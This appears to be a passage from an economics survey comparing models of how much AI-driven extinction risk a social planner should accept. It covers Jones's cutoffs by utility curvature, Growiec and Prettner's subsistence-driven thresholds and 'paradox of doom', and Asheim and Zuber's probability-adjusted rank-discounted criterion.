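With growth of 10% and a risk of 1% per year of use, the right side is 10. Under logarithmic utility, consumption must rise 55-fold for the value of life to rise from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years of use and carries a 33% chance of extinction. With $\eta = 2$, the value of life rises much faster, and the planner stops after 4.5 years, when consumption is 57% higher and the accumulated risk is 4%. If each year of use carries a 2% risk, the right side is only 5, and the planner never starts. Jones made up both risk levels for illustration.

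Poorer people have more reason to gamble in this model because they gain more from extra consumption. With $\eta = 2$, someone at half of average US consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption. Even at a 2% risk per year of use, that person would want the AI to run for over five years, at a total risk of about 10%. A single planner for the whole world would have to settle a disagreement between richer and poorer people over how much risk to take, which can't be seen from average consumption alone.

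In Jones's other model, the only danger is at the moment of adoption, when AI either kills everyone or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, both in this case and if AI makes consumption infinite at once or also halves the death rate from other causes.

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
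| η = 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| η = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| η = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones (2025) summarises the cut-off as 33% for logarithmic utility and 2% or less for $\eta$ of 2 or 3, in slides for a later project, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* But the working paper's figure for $\eta = 2$ is 4.9%.

The fall is steep because utility has a ceiling when $\eta$ is above 1. If today's consumption is 1 and $\eta = 2$, Jones's utility function is $7 - 1/c$. People already have a utility of 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Discounting and mortality together reduce the weight on the future by 2% a year, so ordinary growth is worth 325 in total and infinite consumption is worth 350. The planner can therefore accept an extinction risk of at most 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%.

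This ceiling does not limit the gains from longer lives. Cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and Jones points out that such a gain is in the same units as the risk of extinction. Part of the benefit is a larger population, since births continue at the same rate while fewer people die. But the formula depends only on the discount rate minus the birth rate, so a planner who counted only people now alive and discounted at 1% would reach the same cut-offs. A planner who added up average utility at each date, regardless of population size, would see no gain from lower mortality.

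The discount rate matters less than the curvature of utility unless mortality also falls. With infinite consumption and $\eta = 2$, lowering the discount rate net of births from 1% to −0.45% reduces the cut-off, the highest acceptable extinction risk, from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves mortality, the same change raises the cut-off from 30% to 91%, because a patient planner puts great weight on a permanently faster-growing population. Jones shows that this does not require endless population growth. If a fixed number of people are born each year, doubling their lifespans doubles the population, and a utilitarian who does not discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that alone.

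Switching from dates to ranks would not change the cut-offs for consumption growth if the population were constant and the planner treated everyone alive at a date as one generation. Immediate extinction scores zero under both criteria, and consumption rises in both futures where humanity survives, so ranks and dates put the generations in the same order. The choice between the two criteria matters when extinction follows a boom, as in the example stream.

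Jones leaves out the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. His planner also considers a 10% chance that everyone dies exactly as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, which would call for lower cut-offs.

### Why two similar models disagree

Growiec and Prettner also use an expected discounted sum, but their main version sums average utility across dates. In their baseline, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, $\delta$ is 3% and $\eta$ is 1.5. The planner accepts AI only if the one-off risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain to come at a known date, she accepts AI only if that date is at least 196 years away. If the risk of extinction keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, she never accepts AI.

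With logarithmic utility, the tolerable one-off risk rises to 45%, and certain extinction becomes acceptable after 42 years. With $\eta = 0.7$, growth outpaces discounting, so expected utility is infinite and the planner accepts any one-off risk short of certainty.

The 0.28% is far below Jones's cut-offs, although Growiec and Prettner assume faster growth and less curvature than his $\eta = 2$ case. Most of the gap comes from where they place death on the utility scale. They measure consumption as a multiple of the subsistence level and set utility to zero at that level. Their results fit a present consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence. For someone who consumes $47,000 a year, subsistence would then be one dollar a year. At $\eta = 1.5$, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 for Jones.

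Replacing their value of life with Jones's, with the rest of the baseline unchanged, raises the tolerable risk more than fifty-fold, from 0.28% to about 16%. Their conclusion that a planner with realistic risk aversion would refuse AI unless it was almost completely safe therefore depends heavily on an assumption about subsistence. That assumption sets the constant that Koopmans' conditions do not determine.

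Patience has opposite effects in their two main cases. Under logarithmic utility, lowering $\delta$ from 5% to 0.2% raises the tolerable one-off risk from 34% to 88%, because the benefits of growth keep accumulating. With $\eta = 1.5$, the same change lowers the tolerable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%. Utility is then so close to its ceiling that further growth adds little, while extinction takes away everything ordinary growth would have brought.

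Growiec and Prettner also ask how much the planner would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI. Under logarithmic utility, she would give up 87.5% of consumption every year forever to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This result is more robust than the 0.28%, since she would still give up about 80% with Jones's value of life, but it assumes that the economy would otherwise grow at 30% a year forever. They conclude that society spends far too little on safety, though the spending figure they cite, about $50 million to reduce catastrophic AI risk, dates from 2020.

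Jones reaches a similar conclusion without giving any weight to future generations. US agencies and economists often value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Spread over two decades, that comes to about 5% of GDP a year. Spending to reduce the risk might not work, so he ran 10 million simulations with different levels of risk and effectiveness. The best level of spending averaged 8% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Adding a modest concern for future generations raised the average to 18%.

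### Whether a higher risk weakens the case for prevention

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that acknowledging extinction risk can make people less willing to prevent it. Let $M$ be the chance of human extinction in each period and $m$ a person's own chance of dying from other causes. Someone who cares only about her own consumption multiplies the value of each later period by $(1-M)(1-m)$, so the two risks affect her in the same way. Someone who cares equally about her descendants, in a family of constant size, multiplies by only $1-M$, because children replace family members who die from other causes, but no one is left to replace them after extinction.

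A higher $M$ therefore makes everyone in the model, selfish or altruistic, discount the future more. Growiec and Prettner infer that long-term investments, including those in survival, become less attractive, and that this makes extinction even more likely. They use expected discounted sums of utility throughout, discounting only for the risk of death, and vary whose utility they count.

They allow one exception, for when people believe that a measure would lower $M$. But lowering $M$ is the purpose of any prevention measure, so the exception covers most of the cases that matter. Suppose that each period brings the same utility, that $B$ is the part of the risk nobody can remove and that $D$ is the part a safety programme would remove. Humanity can expect about $1/(B+D)$ periods without the programme and $1/B$ with it, so the programme adds

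$$\frac1B-\frac1{B+D}.$$

With $B$ at 1%, raising the estimate of $D$ from 1% to 9% increases the gain from 50 periods to 90, so evidence that AI is more dangerous than people thought strengthens the case for making it safe. Evidence of other, unavoidable dangers weakens that case, because raising the estimate of $B$ from 1% to 5%, with $D$ at 1%, cuts the gain from 50 periods to about 3.

The paradox might still describe how people behave. Someone who hears that AI may end the world could conclude that nothing will help and stop saving or supporting costly policies. The paper derives discount factors but does not model decisions to invest in prevention, and it offers no evidence that people who come to fear extinction act this way.

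### Counting possible people by their probability

The criteria in Jones and in Growiec and Prettner are sums, so it is easy to take their expectations. Rank-discounting is harder because one must decide whether someone who may never exist should take up a rank. Asheim and Zuber (2016), in *Evaluating intergenerational risks*, argue that a person like this should take up part of a rank.

Their list contains possible people, each with a well-being level and a probability of existing. They assume that people are born only after chance has settled what kind of world they will enter. Someone who would live at 4 in one future and at 20 in another therefore counts as two possible people. The planner sorts everyone from worst-off to best-off, and each person takes up a width on the scale equal to his or her probability. Write $\nu$ for the expected number of people and $x_{[s]}$ for the level found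 at point $s$ on the scale. **Probability-adjusted rank-discounted critical-level utilitarianism** gives the score

$$\int_0^{\nu}e^{-\delta s}\bigl(u(x_{[s]})-u(c)\bigr)\,ds,\qquad \delta=-\ln\beta.$$

If everyone is certain to exist, the ranking is the same as under their earlier criterion for populations of different sizes.

Asheim and Zuber derive the formula from seven axioms, adapted from the seven they used without risk. The main change is **probability-adjusted Suppes–Sen**, which compares two prospects with the same expected number of people. One is better if its level is at least as high at every point on the sorted scale and higher at some points. When the expected number is one, this is **first-order stochastic dominance**, a standard condition in decision theory. It implies that moving probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves a gamble. For example, a 60% chance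 of life at 20 and a 40% chance of life at 4 must be better than a 50% chance of each.

Together with continuity, the axiom also implies that one certain person at 20 counts the same as two possible people at 20 who each have a one-half chance of existing. All three coin-toss options in the earlier table are then equally good, because each has, in expectation, one person at 4 and one at 20. The criterion therefore gives no weight to fair chances or to everyone sharing the same fate, but it does respond to inequality across all possible people. Asheim and Zuber defend this by arguing that if one possible future is catastrophic, helping the people in it takes priority, and inequality in the good futures matters less.

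For a single person facing a lottery, the formula gives extra weight to bad outcomes. At $\beta = 0.5$ with linear utility, an even chance of 4 or 20 is worth 10.6 instead of 12. Decision theorists call this **rank-dependent expected utility**, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 it becomes ordinary expected utility.

When humanity faces a constant risk of extinction and well-being rises over time, later generations get less weight, both because they are better off and because they are less likely to exist. With a 90% chance of survival each period and $\beta = 0.9$, generation 2 counts about 18% less than generation 1, compared with 10% less under extinction discounting alone. If well-being falls over time, later generations get more weight for being worse off but still get less for being less likely to exist.

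### What the probability-adjusted criterion implies about extinction

If everyone would live equally well, only the expected number of people matters. Ten billion people for certain are exactly as good as a coin toss between twenty billion and none. A planner who thinks it especially bad to risk everything at once needs a different criterion.

Under this criterion, a planner can also accept very high risks of extinction. Suppose steady and early sacrifice both last for 100 generations with one person in each, and let $\beta = 0.9$ and $c = 0$. The planner would then accept a 96% chance of early extinction to get early sacrifice rather than steady. At that risk, the expected number of people at 20 is almost 4, and the hundred people at 10 under steady don't outweigh them because ranks beyond the first few dozen get almost no weight. As the number of generations grows without limit, she accepts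 any risk of early extinction below 100%.

When well-being is falling, the planner may even prefer a higher risk of extinction. Suppose three generations live at 20 and seven more would follow at 4, again with $\beta = 0.9$ and linear utility. The score, multiplied by $\delta$, is 4.7 if all ten generations exist. It rises to 5.0 if the last seven have only a one-half chance of existing and to 5.4 if they certainly never exist. Those seven generations have lives worth living, but they occupy the lowest ranks and so reduce the weight on the first three. Asheim and Zuber acknowledge this implication of their criterion. They suggest that counting people's concern for their descendants as part of well-being might correct it, but they leave that for later work.

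The expected rank-discounted value in the first table avoids this reversal if missing generations count as zeros. Fleurbaey's ex post approach would likewise score each possible history by rank and then average the scores. Asheim and Zuber mention it as an alternative they do not pursue. Averaging scores this way conflicts with people's prospects at $p = 0.4$.

### Plans that depend on what did not happen

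Even without risk, rank-discounting lets past generations affect a choice. The probability-adjusted version also lets people in futures that never come about affect it. Suppose a coin toss decides between two worlds. In one, ten generations live at 9 and then humanity ends. In the other, the government can choose between steady and early sacrifice. At $\beta = 0.5$ with linear utility and $c = 0$, a planner who plans before the toss scores steady at 9.03 and early sacrifice at 8.95 (again multiplying by $\delta$), so she plans for steady.

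Suppose the coin has landed and the government can now choose. If the planner ignores the world that did not occur, steady scores 10 and early sacrifice scores 14, so she abandons her plan. Counting the ten generations at 9 had reversed the ranking, as counting the four past generations at 9 did in the earlier example.

Peter Hammond suggested in 1983 that a planner who judges each situation only by what can still happen will keep to her plans only if she maximises expected utility. Asheim and Zuber's criterion does not maximise it. The planner could stay consistent by keeping the unrealised worlds in her list for ever, but she would need a record of everyone who might have lived and how well off they would have been. Asheim and Zuber find it more promising for her to plan around the choices her successors will make, which is their approach in the case without risk, though this can leave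 her with a worse result than binding her successors would.
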